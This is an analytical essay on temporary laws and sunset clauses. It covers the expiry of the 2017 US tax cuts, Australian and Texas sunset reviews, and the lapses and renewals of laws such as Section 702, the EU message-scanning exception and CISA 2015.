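An expiry date can also help sponsors avoid compromising with the other party. In December 2017 a Republican Congress passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act without any Democratic votes in the Senate. Its sponsors used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority but restricts their official cost. To limit that cost, they set many provisions to expire in December 2025, including 23 sections that cut individual income taxes.

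The expiry dates lowered the official cost because budget estimates cover a fixed period, in this case ten years. Underhill and Ayres put the projected cost at $1.5 trillion, compared with $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the lower one is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the enacted law and the higher one comes from a budget watchdog's analysis of a Senate bill in November 2017. The watchdog said lawmakers would probably extend the cuts before they ended.

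In July 2025, Congress made most of the expiring individual tax cuts permanent through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Republicans again controlled the presidency and both chambers, and they passed the act through reconciliation without Democratic votes. In Oh's terms, the pivotal senator was the one who completed a simple majority, so renewal was much easier than it would have been if it had needed 60 votes. If Democrats had won either chamber or the presidency in 2024, Republicans would have had to bargain or let the cuts expire.

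Senate Republicans also changed the baseline they used to measure the 2025 bill's cost. The new baseline assumed the expiring tax cuts would continue, so making them permanent appeared to cost almost nothing. The 2017 estimate had assumed the cuts would end, which left out most of their cost after 2025. Kysar had warned in 2011 that expiry dates would not restrain spending if Congress could change the baseline, since Congress enforces its own budget rules.

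### What lobbies bring to a renewal

Congress has used expiry dates in tax law for decades, though the 2017 tax cuts were unusually large. Kysar argues that legislators benefit from repeated renewals because interest groups keep offering campaign contributions and other support. Legislators can also threaten a permanent tax break, but a threat to let a temporary one lapse is easier to carry out. Campaign finance law strengthens the incentive by limiting how much a donor may give at one time, so several small bargains can raise more money than one large one.

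Much of Kysar's evidence is anecdotal. When a staff member asked why the tax breaks were not made permanent, one member of Congress replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" President Obama's 2011 budget proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, but Senate Republicans wrote back asking to have it extended and improved instead. Kysar sees their request as a sign of how lucrative renewals had become, though senators may have had other reasons, such as the higher official cost of a permanent credit.

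The tax scholar George Yin objects that legislators do not need expiry dates to keep donors interested. If demand for new laws is unlimited, a legislator can make one tax break permanent and then seek support in return for another. Kysar replies that each legislator probably has only a few groups with enough at stake to pay heavily. Kysar's figures also raise a doubt about the argument from contribution limits. Of the money senators received from political action committees, which collect and distribute donations, on average only about 12% came from committees that gave them $5,000 or more. The usual limit for such a committee is $5,000 per election, so most of this money came from committees that could legally have given more.

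Fagan's thesis offers a more favourable model of the same repeated dealings. Like Gersen, Fagan expects a lobby that wants an extension to supply useful information. By passing a temporary law, the legislature postpones some of the political disadvantages of acting and can wait to see what the lobby reveals. Under some conditions, the legislature can even signal its commitment to a policy better with a temporary law than with a permanent one. Fagan's *Law and the Limits of Government* sets out conditions under which each type of law would be better for society.

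Fagan illustrates the model with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, an awkward choice because the industry gave misleading testimony before the act first passed. That testimony does not refute Fagan's argument, which is about what lobbies reveal before an extension. A better test would be whether legislators change the law's terms in response to what they learn. Congress's 2005 changes to the programme fit the model better than a routine extension would. But legislators can collect both information and contributions from the same lobby, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

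Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, accept Kysar's argument about tax law but say it does not apply equally to other fields. For AI, much depends on who needs the law renewed. Companies that benefit from a temporary exemption, or from a temporary ban on state AI laws, would have to keep persuading legislators to extend it, as the beneficiaries of a tax break do. If the law instead imposed a temporary safety duty, the same companies might want it to lapse, and the public groups that support it would have to find the money and votes to renew it.

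## What happens to rules and agencies under general sunset laws

Gersen and Kysar rely mostly on individual laws, which a scholar can choose because they illustrate a point. A general sunset law covers hundreds or thousands of rules at once, most of them too routine to be chosen as examples, so it gives a fairer picture of how many rules end and how many come back.

### A ten-year limit in Australia

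In Australia, ministers and agencies fill in the detail of federal Acts with regulations and other legal instruments. A 2003 law automatically repeals most of these instruments about ten years after they are registered, on either 1 April or 1 October. If the government still needs one, it has to make a replacement. This is easier than getting a renewal through the US Congress because Parliament does not have to vote. Either chamber can reject the new instrument, but the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2023) counts only 41 rejections of any kind between 2010 and 2022, out of thousands of instruments.

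The 2003 law also required a review of the system after 12 years. The Attorney-General's Department reported the results in its *Report on the Operation of the Sunsetting Provisions in the Legislation Act* (2017). The review gave outcomes for 1,215 of the 2,024 instruments that the government had listed as due to expire, according to figures quoted in Stephen Argument's *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*

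| Outcome | Instruments | Share of all 2,024 | Share of the 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to lapse | 413 | 20% | 34% |
| Repealed | 340 | 17% | 28% |
| Replaced | 462 | 23% | 38% |
| No outcome given | 809 | 40% | – |

Most of the other 809 were probably not yet due. The Attorney-General has to give Parliament each list of instruments up to 18 months before they expire. In the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*, the lists for April 2015 to October 2018 add up to 2,025 instruments, almost exactly the review's total. The review had to be finished by 1 October 2017, and the last three lists, with 621 instruments, covered that day and two dates in 2018.

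Up to 621 of the 809 may therefore have been in force with their sunset date still to come, or fewer if ministers had already repealed or replaced some of them. At least 188 others had passed their original date without lapsing or being repealed or replaced, most likely because of postponements and exemptions. The Attorney-General can align the dates of related instruments so that officials can review them together, and the Australian Law Reform Commission mentions seven such reviews covering more than 120 instruments.

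The share of instruments that lapsed depends on the denominator. An instrument can lapse only on its expiry date, so the 413 that lapsed should be compared with the roughly 1,400 that had reached theirs, which gives 29%. They make up 20% of all the instruments listed and 34% of those with a known outcome. If repeals are included, 62% of the instruments with a known outcome disappeared without a replacement.

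Even so, the figures contradict the idea that governments simply renew everything. If all 462 replacements had been exact copies, renewal by default would still have accounted for only 38% of the known outcomes. However, the count does not show how much difference the lost rules made. It counts a one-page notice the same as a thick book of regulations, and some of the 413 may have had no practical effect for years. It also does not separate needed rules from needless ones, so it cannot settle whether Gersen or Kysar is right about how well lawmakers tell them apart.

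The figures are also getting old. The lists for April 2019 to April 2027 contain another 3,265 entries, well over the number the review covered, although an instrument with a postponed date may appear twice.

### How the largest regulations escaped

The rules that affect the most people may never be listed for expiry. The 2003 law exempted 50 types of instrument and let the government add others by regulation. The exemptions made by regulation had grown from six classes to 58 by the time Parliament reorganised the system. Since 2016 most exemptions have been in regulations instead of the Act, so a minister can exempt a rule without Parliament passing a law.

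In late 2016 the government exempted the Migration Regulations 1994, which set the conditions for millions of visas and would otherwise have expired on 1 October 2018. It replaced the sunset clause with a weak review clause, under which the responsible department would review the regulations every ten years but had no duty to publish the results or act on them. The government gave no reason for the exemption in the accompanying document.

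A Senate committee spent most of 2017 asking for a justification for the exemption. The minister eventually answered that remaking the regulations would be expensive, that visa holders and applicants would face uncertainty during the changeover, and that frequent amendments already kept the text up to date. The committee was not persuaded, but it withdrew its motions to reject the change, and the exemption stood.

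Argument, who was the committee's legal adviser for most of this period, points out that regulations that were up to date should have been cheap to review and remake. This answers the complaint about drafting costs well, but not the complaint about uncertainty. Someone with an undecided visa application needs to know which version applies, even if the old text was up to date. The exemption's timing is harder to defend. Ministers granted it just before the statutory review of the sunset system, and the reviewers could do little except describe the dispute.

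The department may have had another reason to be cautious. Officials had expected to rewrite Australia's civil aviation safety regulations in two years, but more than twenty years later, when Argument wrote, they still hadn't finished. Those regulations had always been exempt from sunsetting.

In August 2017 the government exempted 17 more sets of regulations, including the Corporations Regulations, which cover companies and financial products. Its best argument was that the federal government had agreed with the states not to change these regulations without the approval of a joint forum, and an automatic repeal would bypass that forum. Yet the 2003 law expressly excluded instruments under the Corporations Act from its general exemption for such joint schemes, and nobody explained what had changed since then. In 2019 the government added regulations on employment and workplace safety to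 the exemptions.

It also argued that expiry would create commercial uncertainty. The 2017 review accepted this as a possible ground for exemption, but the Australian Law Reform Commission warns that this ground may protect the large, entrenched instruments that most need regular review. The Senate committee later suggested that if certainty is that important to an industry, Parliament should put the rule in an Act. Parliament would then debate the rule in full once, though an Act normally has no expiry date either.

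The Australian Senate has objected to exemptions from sunsetting but has not ended them. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Resolutions relating to oversight of delegated legislation*, the Senate adopted recommendations in June 2021 to stress the importance of sunsetting and to order the Attorney-General to explain the exemptions. The next statutory review, the Attorney-General's Department's *2021-22 Review of the Legislation Act 2003* (2021), concluded that the existing exemptions were generally appropriate. It described the Act as a whole as "fit for purpose" and made 28 recommendations for improvement.

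### Late work and unchanged rules

A department that is not ready can ask the Attorney-General to postpone an expiry date, now by up to two years. Sometimes this saves officials from remaking regulations in much the same form and then replacing them soon afterwards. In a certificate on the Federal Register of Legislation (2017), for example, the Attorney-General gave one set of regulations another 12 months because the government was about to reorganise its security agencies.

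In other cases the department had not finished in time. The Attorney-General's Department, which runs the sunset system, had directions on government legal services that were due to expire in April 2016. The Attorney-General postponed the expiry by a year, the maximum then available, but the department still had not settled its changes. It issued new directions on 29 March 2017, three days before the new deadline, and expected to update them again later.

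The maritime safety authority's code of practice came even closer to pure renewal by default. The employment minister remade the code, which ran to more than 200 pages, nine days before it expired. Its content was unchanged, and the explanation took up two pages. The government had known about the deadline since 2003. The new version was to last only two years while a working group finished its review, which at least kept some pressure on the group.

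A postponement can also lead to proper work, as it did with the Copyright Regulations. Officials used an extra year to publish a draft, consult widely and take objections into account, and they finished more than three months early.

Nobody has published how many of the 462 replacements were copies. The 2017 review received several submissions saying that poor planning sometimes led to copies. Argument collected examples to criticise the system, so they don't show how common the problem is. All of them concern rules that survived too easily, and none concerns a needed rule that lapsed because somebody forgot it.

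Poor preparation contributed to the trouble, because the federal drafting office did not offer general training on sunsetting until 2016–17, after the first large group of instruments had expired in 2015. Some agencies object to the system itself because it makes them review every instrument, even when the likely benefit doesn't justify the work. The Australian Law Reform Commission also cites scholars who would drop the fixed cycle and make departments responsible for maintaining their rules continuously. The 2017 reviewers considered prescribing what every review must cover, but feared that agencies would then do only the minimum.

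### Agency reviews in Texas

American states mostly applied sunset laws to agencies. Colorado passed one of the first in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. By the 1990s several states had repealed their laws or replaced them with performance audits, which examine an agency without putting it at risk of closure. Texas kept its system, and its many years of figures are evidence of what a well-staffed sunset process does.

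A Texas agency closes on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. Before that date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission evaluate the agency and recommend changes. The commission, which has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, then holds hearings, decides which changes to support and sends them to the full legislature. The legislature can include those changes in the bill that continues the agency.

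Closures are rare. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that, following 603 reviews since 1977, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 while transferring or merging their work. The outright abolitions amount to 7% of reviews, and all abolitions to 16%. These percentages understate the chance that an agency will eventually close, because the same agency may go through several reviews. They also include reviews that could not have ended in closure. In the 2024–25 round, nine of the 12 bodies reviewed were not subject to abolition. The prison system was subject to abolition, but the legislature continued it for 12 years.

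Most of the closures came early. In about 2013, after 36 years of sunset review, the Sunset Advisory Commission counted 37 agencies abolished outright and 42 abolished with some functions transferred. If it has kept the same definitions, Texas abolished only five more outright in the next 12 or so years. Lawmakers may have dealt with the obvious candidates first, or agencies may have learned how to survive a review.

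Changes to surviving agencies are much more common. The commission says that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law, and that its work has returned $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985. Around 2013, it estimated the return at about $25 for a slightly different period. Both returns are the commission's own estimates, and the earlier one was based on the budget forecasts attached to bills, so neither measures what the state actually saved. The 80% figure is better evidence that the deadline matters, though lawmakers might have adopted some of the same changes without a deadline.

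The legislature can also move the deadline. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed changing the higher education board's expiry date from 2025 to 2029. A legislator can defend such a change as a way to spread out the reviews, but it would give the agency four more years without a review.

### Idaho and Tennessee

Idaho and Tennessee put expiry dates on rules, and Tennessee also has a sunset law for agencies. Idaho's rules were due to expire every year, and the legislature renewed them all by default in a single annual bill. In 2019 the two chambers fell into a dispute and adjourned without passing the bill, which left more than 8,000 pages of rules about to lapse.

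Governor Brad Little's administration reissued as temporary rules the ones it wanted to keep and let others expire. Little later ordered agencies to reconsider their rules chapter by chapter, starting from scratch. Idaho ended up with a shorter rulebook, but as the result of a quarrel. In the system's most important year, the governor's officials decided which rules survived, even though the system was meant to give legislators control over regulation.

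In Tennessee, a new permanent rule expires on 30 June of the year after the agency files it, unless the legislature extends it. Legislators usually extend rules in bulk and can extend them indefinitely. For most rules, the expiry date therefore works as a delayed approval vote, with no second deadline for reviewing the rule once better evidence is available.

Brian Baugus and Feler Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015) treats sunset reviews mainly as a way for legislatures to regain control over executive agencies. Texas fits that account well, because legislators sit on the commission and have staff to investigate for them. The account is a poor fit for Idaho's annual bill, because legislators vote on thousands of pages at once and have little power over any particular rule unless they are willing to risk losing the rest.

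The Mercatus Center, the market-oriented research centre that published their study, has also done much of the work on the volume of state regulation. Its researchers count words such as "shall" and "must" that usually signal a legal requirement. The method can track thousands of pages consistently and would detect a large cut like Idaho's. But it counts an obsolete filing requirement the same as a requirement that prevents deaths. A lower total could mean that a state has removed needless burdens, useful protections, or rules that nobody was following.

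### The claim about economic growth

In a 2026 summary for the Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, Ryan Quandt makes the much bolder claim that state sunset laws were associated with a 27% rise, or about $9,000, in real economic output per person within ten years. The figure comes from a 2025 paper by Quandt and Tanner Jones in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, based on about sixty years of state data.

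The effect is implausibly large. An extra 27% over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of additional growth a year. American output per person has historically grown by about 2% a year, so a sunset law would have more than doubled a typical state's growth rate for a decade. Quandt adds that the gains taper off after about five years, so the early boost would have to be even larger.

It is hard to see how the reviews could have produced a gain this large. Texas, with one of the most active systems, claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1977, or about $35 for each of its roughly 31 million residents. Almost all of a $9,000 gain would have to come from lighter or better regulation, but the laws mostly dealt with agencies. Quandt's explanation is that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, which fits the timing of the Texas closures but not the size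 of the effect.

Oil prices are another possible explanation. Texas and Colorado adopted their laws in the late 1970s, shortly before a jump in oil prices enriched states that produced energy. Prices fell sharply in the mid-1980s. Unless a study closely matched states on energy production, the boom and its end could look like an effect of sunset laws that faded over time. States may also have changed taxes or other regulations around the time they passed these laws.

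Quandt's own checks suggest a smaller number. Some groups of states show small or even negative effects. Excluding states without a good match made the average "meaningfully smaller", which suggests that a few states produced the largest estimates. Only four states adopted laws that put expiry dates on rules, so the evidence on those laws is thinner. Tennessee stands out with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person, but it is hard to separate a law's effect in one state from whatever else happened there.

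Both researchers also have a stake in the subject. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for deregulation in the states, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies, which sells governments software for reviewing their rules. The paper appeared in an academic journal, and these ties don't make its analysis wrong, but the 27% figure deserves almost no weight in a decision about whether to adopt a sunset law. The more modest conclusion that early reviews do more than later ones has better support because the Texas counts also suggest it.

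### Federal spending that outlives its authorization

The US Congress puts expiry dates on a great deal of spending, but many of them have little effect. A federal programme can depend on up to three kinds of legal provision. One creates the programme and sets out what it does. A second, called an authorization of appropriations, gives guidance on how much Congress should spend on it. The third, an appropriation, provides the money. When the authorization of appropriations expires, the provision that created the programme usually remains in force, and Congress can keep funding the programme.

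House and Senate rules restrict appropriations that have no current authorization, but the two chambers have often suspended or waived those rules. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (August 2026) gives the latest count, which the table compares with two earlier years. The US fiscal year starts in October and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends.

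| Fiscal year | Authorizations already expired | Those linked to current funding | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2025 | 1,326 | 457 | $500 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2025) links money to only 457 of the 1,326 expired authorizations, about a third. The others may have received nothing in 2025, or Congress may have funded them through a broader budget item that the analysts could not match to a particular authorization. One programme can also have several authorizations, so 1,326 is not the number of expired programmes.

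The number of expired authorizations is rising. It was 1,118 in fiscal 2022, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the federal government, and another 308 were due to expire during fiscal 2026. The money provided under expired authorizations has hardly changed since 2024, and most of it goes to a few large programmes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* attributes $470 billion of that year's $516 billion to 24 laws. The office warns that matching money to authorizations requires judgment, so small changes from year to year mean little.

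In 2024, almost half of the expired authorizations were at least ten years out of date, and the oldest had expired in 1980. Programmes whose authorizations had expired more than a decade earlier received $320 billion. Congress had not renewed those authorizations, even by default, because the programmes could continue without them.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, calls this a failure of oversight and describes the programmes as zombies. That is only partly fair, because Congress still votes each year on whether to keep paying for most of them. But it can avoid separately reviewing whether a programme's design and spending targets still make sense. Congress still does that review for defence, passing a new authorization act every year.

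## What happens when a single temporary law reaches its expiry date

The Australian and Texas figures show how many rules and agencies ended, but not how the decisions were made. Contested laws leave a fuller record of votes, objections and failed compromises.

That record contains two kinds of lapse. In a lapse by judgment, the people with the power to renew a law decide that it should end. In a lapse by deadlock, some of them, perhaps most, want to renew it, but they cannot agree on terms or someone with enough power prevents a vote. The table follows eight laws from their first term to the latest outcome.

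| Law | First term | Later end dates | Evidence before the votes | Outcome and likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent counsel statute (US) | October 1978 to October 1983 | January 1988; December 1992 (gap until June 1994); 30 June 1999 | Two decades of investigations, but no formal evaluation | Lapse by judgment, after both parties turned against it |
| Assault weapons ban (US) | September 1994 to 13 September 2004 | None | Official studies, which found small or unclear effects | Lapse by deadlock between the two chambers |
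| Patriot Act surveillance powers (US) | October 2001 to 31 December 2005 | 3 February and 10 March 2006; 31 December 2009; 28 February 2010; 28 February and 27 May 2011; 1 June 2015; 15 December 2019; 15 March 2020 | Little at first; critical reviews in 2014 and 2020 | Most became permanent in 2006; the rest lapsed by deadlock in 2020 |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (US) | November 2002 to 31 December 2005 | End of 2007; end of 2014 (12-day gap); end of 2020; end of 2027 | A Treasury assessment in 2005 | Renewed, with broad support in both parties |
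| Section 702 (US) | July 2008 to 31 December 2012 | 31 December 2017; 19 January 2018; 31 December 2023; 19 April 2024; 20 April, 30 April and 12 June 2026 | Reviews of FBI misuse; a court opinion of 2026 is still secret | Lapse by deadlock, though surveillance continues |
| Message-scanning exception (EU) | August 2021 to 3 August 2024 | 3 April 2026 (gap until July); April 2028 | An official report that could not reach a firm conclusion | Renewed in a narrower form after a deadlock |
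| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (US) | December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | 30 January, 30 September and 11 December 2026 | Support from industry and outside experts | Two lapses by deadlock, then short extensions |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (Utah) | May 2024 to 1 May 2025 | 1 July 2027 | Less than a year of experience | Renewed and amended before its first expiry date |

### A law that both parties gave up on

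After the Watergate scandal, Congress wanted prosecutors who could investigate senior officials without answering to the president. A 1978 law let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel at the attorney general's request. Congress renewed the law twice. Then Senate Republicans who resented the long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran blocked another renewal, and the law lapsed in December 1992.

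In January 1994, while the law was lapsed, Attorney General Janet Reno used ordinary powers to appoint Robert Fiske to investigate President Clinton's property investments. Congress restored the law that June, and the panel of judges then replaced Fiske with Kenneth Starr, whose inquiry eventually led to Clinton's impeachment.

By 1999 both parties had seen the US independent counsel law used against their own presidents. Attorney General Janet Reno's Justice Department opposed renewal, and independent counsel Kenneth Starr told a Senate committee that Congress should let the law expire. Legislators had plenty of evidence from about twenty investigations, though no one had formally evaluated the law. It expired on 30 June. Starr's office continued because the statute allowed pending investigations to finish, and the Justice Department issued its own regulations for new cases. With both parties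 opposed, Congress could probably have repealed a permanent law too, so the expiry date may have made little difference.

### The assault weapons ban

The 1994 ban covered certain semi-automatic weapons and new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit in a Congress closely divided over the ban, and the House had approved its version by only 216 to 214.

After the Republicans won control of the House, it voted 239 to 173 in March 1996 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the bill. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban for ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected the whole bill 90 to 8. House leaders refused to hold a vote on renewal, and President George W. Bush, who had said he would sign one, did not press them. The ban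 expired on 13 September.

In both 1996 and 2004, the House opposed the ban and the Senate protected it. This split kept the ban in force in 1996 but let it expire in 2004.

The available evidence could not settle the matter, because ten years was too short to test a restriction that applied only to new products. The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department's research institute in 2004. In the cities studied, the share of gun crimes involving the banned weapons had fallen by 17% to 72%, but criminals continued to use other guns with large magazines. Koper expected any effect of renewal on gun violence to be small at best. Opponents could cite that conclusion, while supporters could answer that the ban had not had time to work, because people could still own and sell the millions of large magazines made before 1994.

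Manufacturers had sold slightly modified versions of the banned rifles throughout the decade. After the ban lapsed, they could sell the original designs again, except in states such as California and New York that had their own bans.

### From temporary to permanent under the Patriot Act

When the Patriot Act's temporary powers came up for renewal, Congress passed two short extensions and then, in March 2006, made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent. It gave new expiry dates to the other two sections and to a related power from 2004. One of those two sections, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret.

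Congress extended these three powers four more times by May 2011. Many members did not know that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In 2013 a leak by the former contractor Edward Snowden exposed this, revealing much more than the renewal votes had. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, found the next year no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

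The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, gave reformers leverage. The House passed a bill to end the bulk collection by 338 to 88, but supporters in the Senate won only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. The Senate also rejected a two-month extension of the existing powers. Once the powers lapsed, senators who had wanted to keep them unchanged had to choose between the House bill and leaving the powers expired, and the bill passed by 67 to 32 on 2 June. The agency stopped bulk collection during the lapse and later restarted it for a transition period that ended in November.

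Congress let the three powers lapse again on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed versions of a renewal, the Senate by 80 to 16, but it never became law because President Trump threatened a veto over an unrelated grievance about surveillance of the 2016 campaign. Evidence about the replacement phone-records programme did not cause the lapse. A new review by the oversight board had found that the programme cost about $100 million over four years and led to only one significant investigation, and the agency had already shut it down. After the lapse, the FBI could still use the powers in investigations that had begun earlier. For new ones it had to rely on an older law that covered only a few types of business, such as hotels and car rental firms.

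### Twelve days without terrorism insurance

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act required the Treasury to assess the programme by the middle of 2005. The Treasury concluded that the programme had helped the market recover but would discourage private insurers from expanding their own cover if it continued unchanged. Congress renewed the programme with higher thresholds for federal support, so the assessment influenced its terms but did not end it.

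In December 2014 the House voted 417 to 7 for another renewal. Senator Tom Coburn, who was about to retire, blocked the bill because it also created a national licensing system for insurance agents. The programme lapsed at the end of the year. The new Congress passed a renewal within days, by 416 to 5 in the House and 93 to 4 in the Senate, and President Obama signed it on 12 January 2015.

Many commercial policies allowed insurers to withdraw terrorism cover if the federal programme ended. There was little sign that they did so in those 12 days, probably because almost everyone expected Congress to act. In 2019 Congress renewed the programme for seven years, a year early and with few changes. The government had still never paid a claim under it, so legislators had no direct evidence of how well the guarantee would work after an attack.

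### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out its history. Congress first granted a similar power in August 2007, for 180 days. That law lapsed in February 2008, and Congress passed Section 702 that July. Every renewal since has set another expiry date.

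Congress also changed the law mainly when renewing it. Reviewers had complained that FBI staff searched the collected messages for information about Americans without proper supervision. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most of these searches in advance, but it also required more types of companies to cooperate. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number had already fallen by about half in 2023, so the 2024 law cannot explain the whole decline.

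The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Republican defectors defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Congress moved the date to 30 April. The House then passed a three-year renewal that the Senate would not take up, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 30 April both chambers agreed to extend the deadline again, to 12 June.

In June the House considered a bill to move the expiry date to 2 July. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Jim Jordan argued for the extension. Thomas Massie, a fellow Republican, read out an article in which Jordan had called for a warrant requirement the year before. Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the intelligence committee, replied that the director has no authority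 to search the Section 702 data.

The bill failed by 198 votes to 218 on 11 June. It needed two thirds because House leaders had used an expedited procedure, but it did not win even a simple majority. The Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against it. The law lapsed because two groups with different objections opposed the bill. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reports that many Democrats would have supported an extension if Trump had reversed the appointment. The Republican opponents wanted stronger privacy protections.

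Surveillance continued after Section 702 ended on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year order in March 2026, which would let collection continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey government directives under that order and are still protected from lawsuits when they do. Crawford had warned that some might refuse. If one does, the government can ask the court to compel it, as it did with a company that resisted after the 2007 law expired.

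This arrangement made it easier to vote against the extension. Jamie Raskin, the Democrat leading the opposition in the debate, told the House that surveillance would continue unchanged until at least March 2027, so members could hold out for better terms without being responsible for an immediate loss of intelligence. But the clause also reduces the pressure on supporters to compromise.

The most relevant evidence, the court's March opinion, remains secret. Raskin said that it showed the FBI evading the 2024 safeguards, and that the bureau did not know how many searches it had run. If he is right, the official count of 7,413 is too low. The two leading members of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government in April to publish the opinion within 15 days, but it had not done so by early December.

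By then Congress had not restored Section 702 either. Supporters hoped to restore it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office in January 2027. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, they were in a hurry because the Democrats had won the midterm elections and the new majority would probably demand reforms. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the programme, predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waited. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill because it would allow too little debate.

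If nobody acts by 17 March, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, so the court could not realistically consider each one separately.

### The EU's message-scanning exception

EU privacy law normally forbids companies from scanning private messages without users' consent. At the end of 2020 that ban began to apply to online messaging services, some of which had been scanning for images of child sexual abuse. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued. The US clearing house that receives reports of these images said that those linked to the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. The amount of abuse may not have changed, because the reports measure only what is detected.

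In 2021 the EU adopted a three-year exception that allowed companies to scan voluntarily while governments and the European Parliament negotiated a permanent law. In 2024 they extended the exception to 3 April 2026, mainly because they had not yet agreed on that law. The European Commission's evaluation in December 2023 had found the companies' data too patchy to establish whether the scanning was proportionate.

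The temporary law lapsed at its second deadline. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament had rejected the governments' proposal to continue scanning without judicial review. In June the governments tried to revive the exception, a step that could backfire, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). On 9 July Parliament dropped its demand for court approval and asked instead to exclude encrypted messages. The governments accepted on 23 July, about 16 weeks after the lapse.

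The restored exception does not cover encrypted messaging services, as CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. It runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*. Parliament gained a concession on encryption as a result of the lapse, but the permanent law meant to replace the exception is still under negotiation.

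### A cybersecurity law with almost no opponents

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and with the government. Its first term ended on 30 September 2025, just as Congress failed to fund the government. The dates since then are:

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
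| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Restored by a temporary funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed during a second, shorter shutdown |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Restored by another funding law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended in advance by a temporary funding law |

The White House, the main industry groups and the experts whom Congress's audit office consulted for a report on AI and cybersecurity all want a long renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Associations of infrastructure operators have asked for a ten-year renewal and cite attacks using AI as one reason it is urgent, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

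The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law and insists that a long-term renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The expiry date gives Paul leverage to make this demand, since he could not have repealed a permanent law alone.

Companies kept their legal protection for information they had shared before each lapse, but could not rely on it for anything they shared during the lapse. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, relays warnings that firms might hold information back. Those warnings came largely from people who wanted the law renewed, and information that companies decide not to share is hard to count. Short extensions burden companies even when Congress passes them on time, because company lawyers have to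 consider what will happen if the next one is late.

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes business groups trying to use the same defence bill as the supporters of Section 702. Popular laws with expiry dates can compete for space in a bill that is likely to pass. Each added measure may also give someone a new reason to object to the whole package, as the insurance agents' licensing plan did in 2014.

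### Utah's early extension

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. It required some businesses to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office to study AI and to give selected firms temporary relief from some rules.

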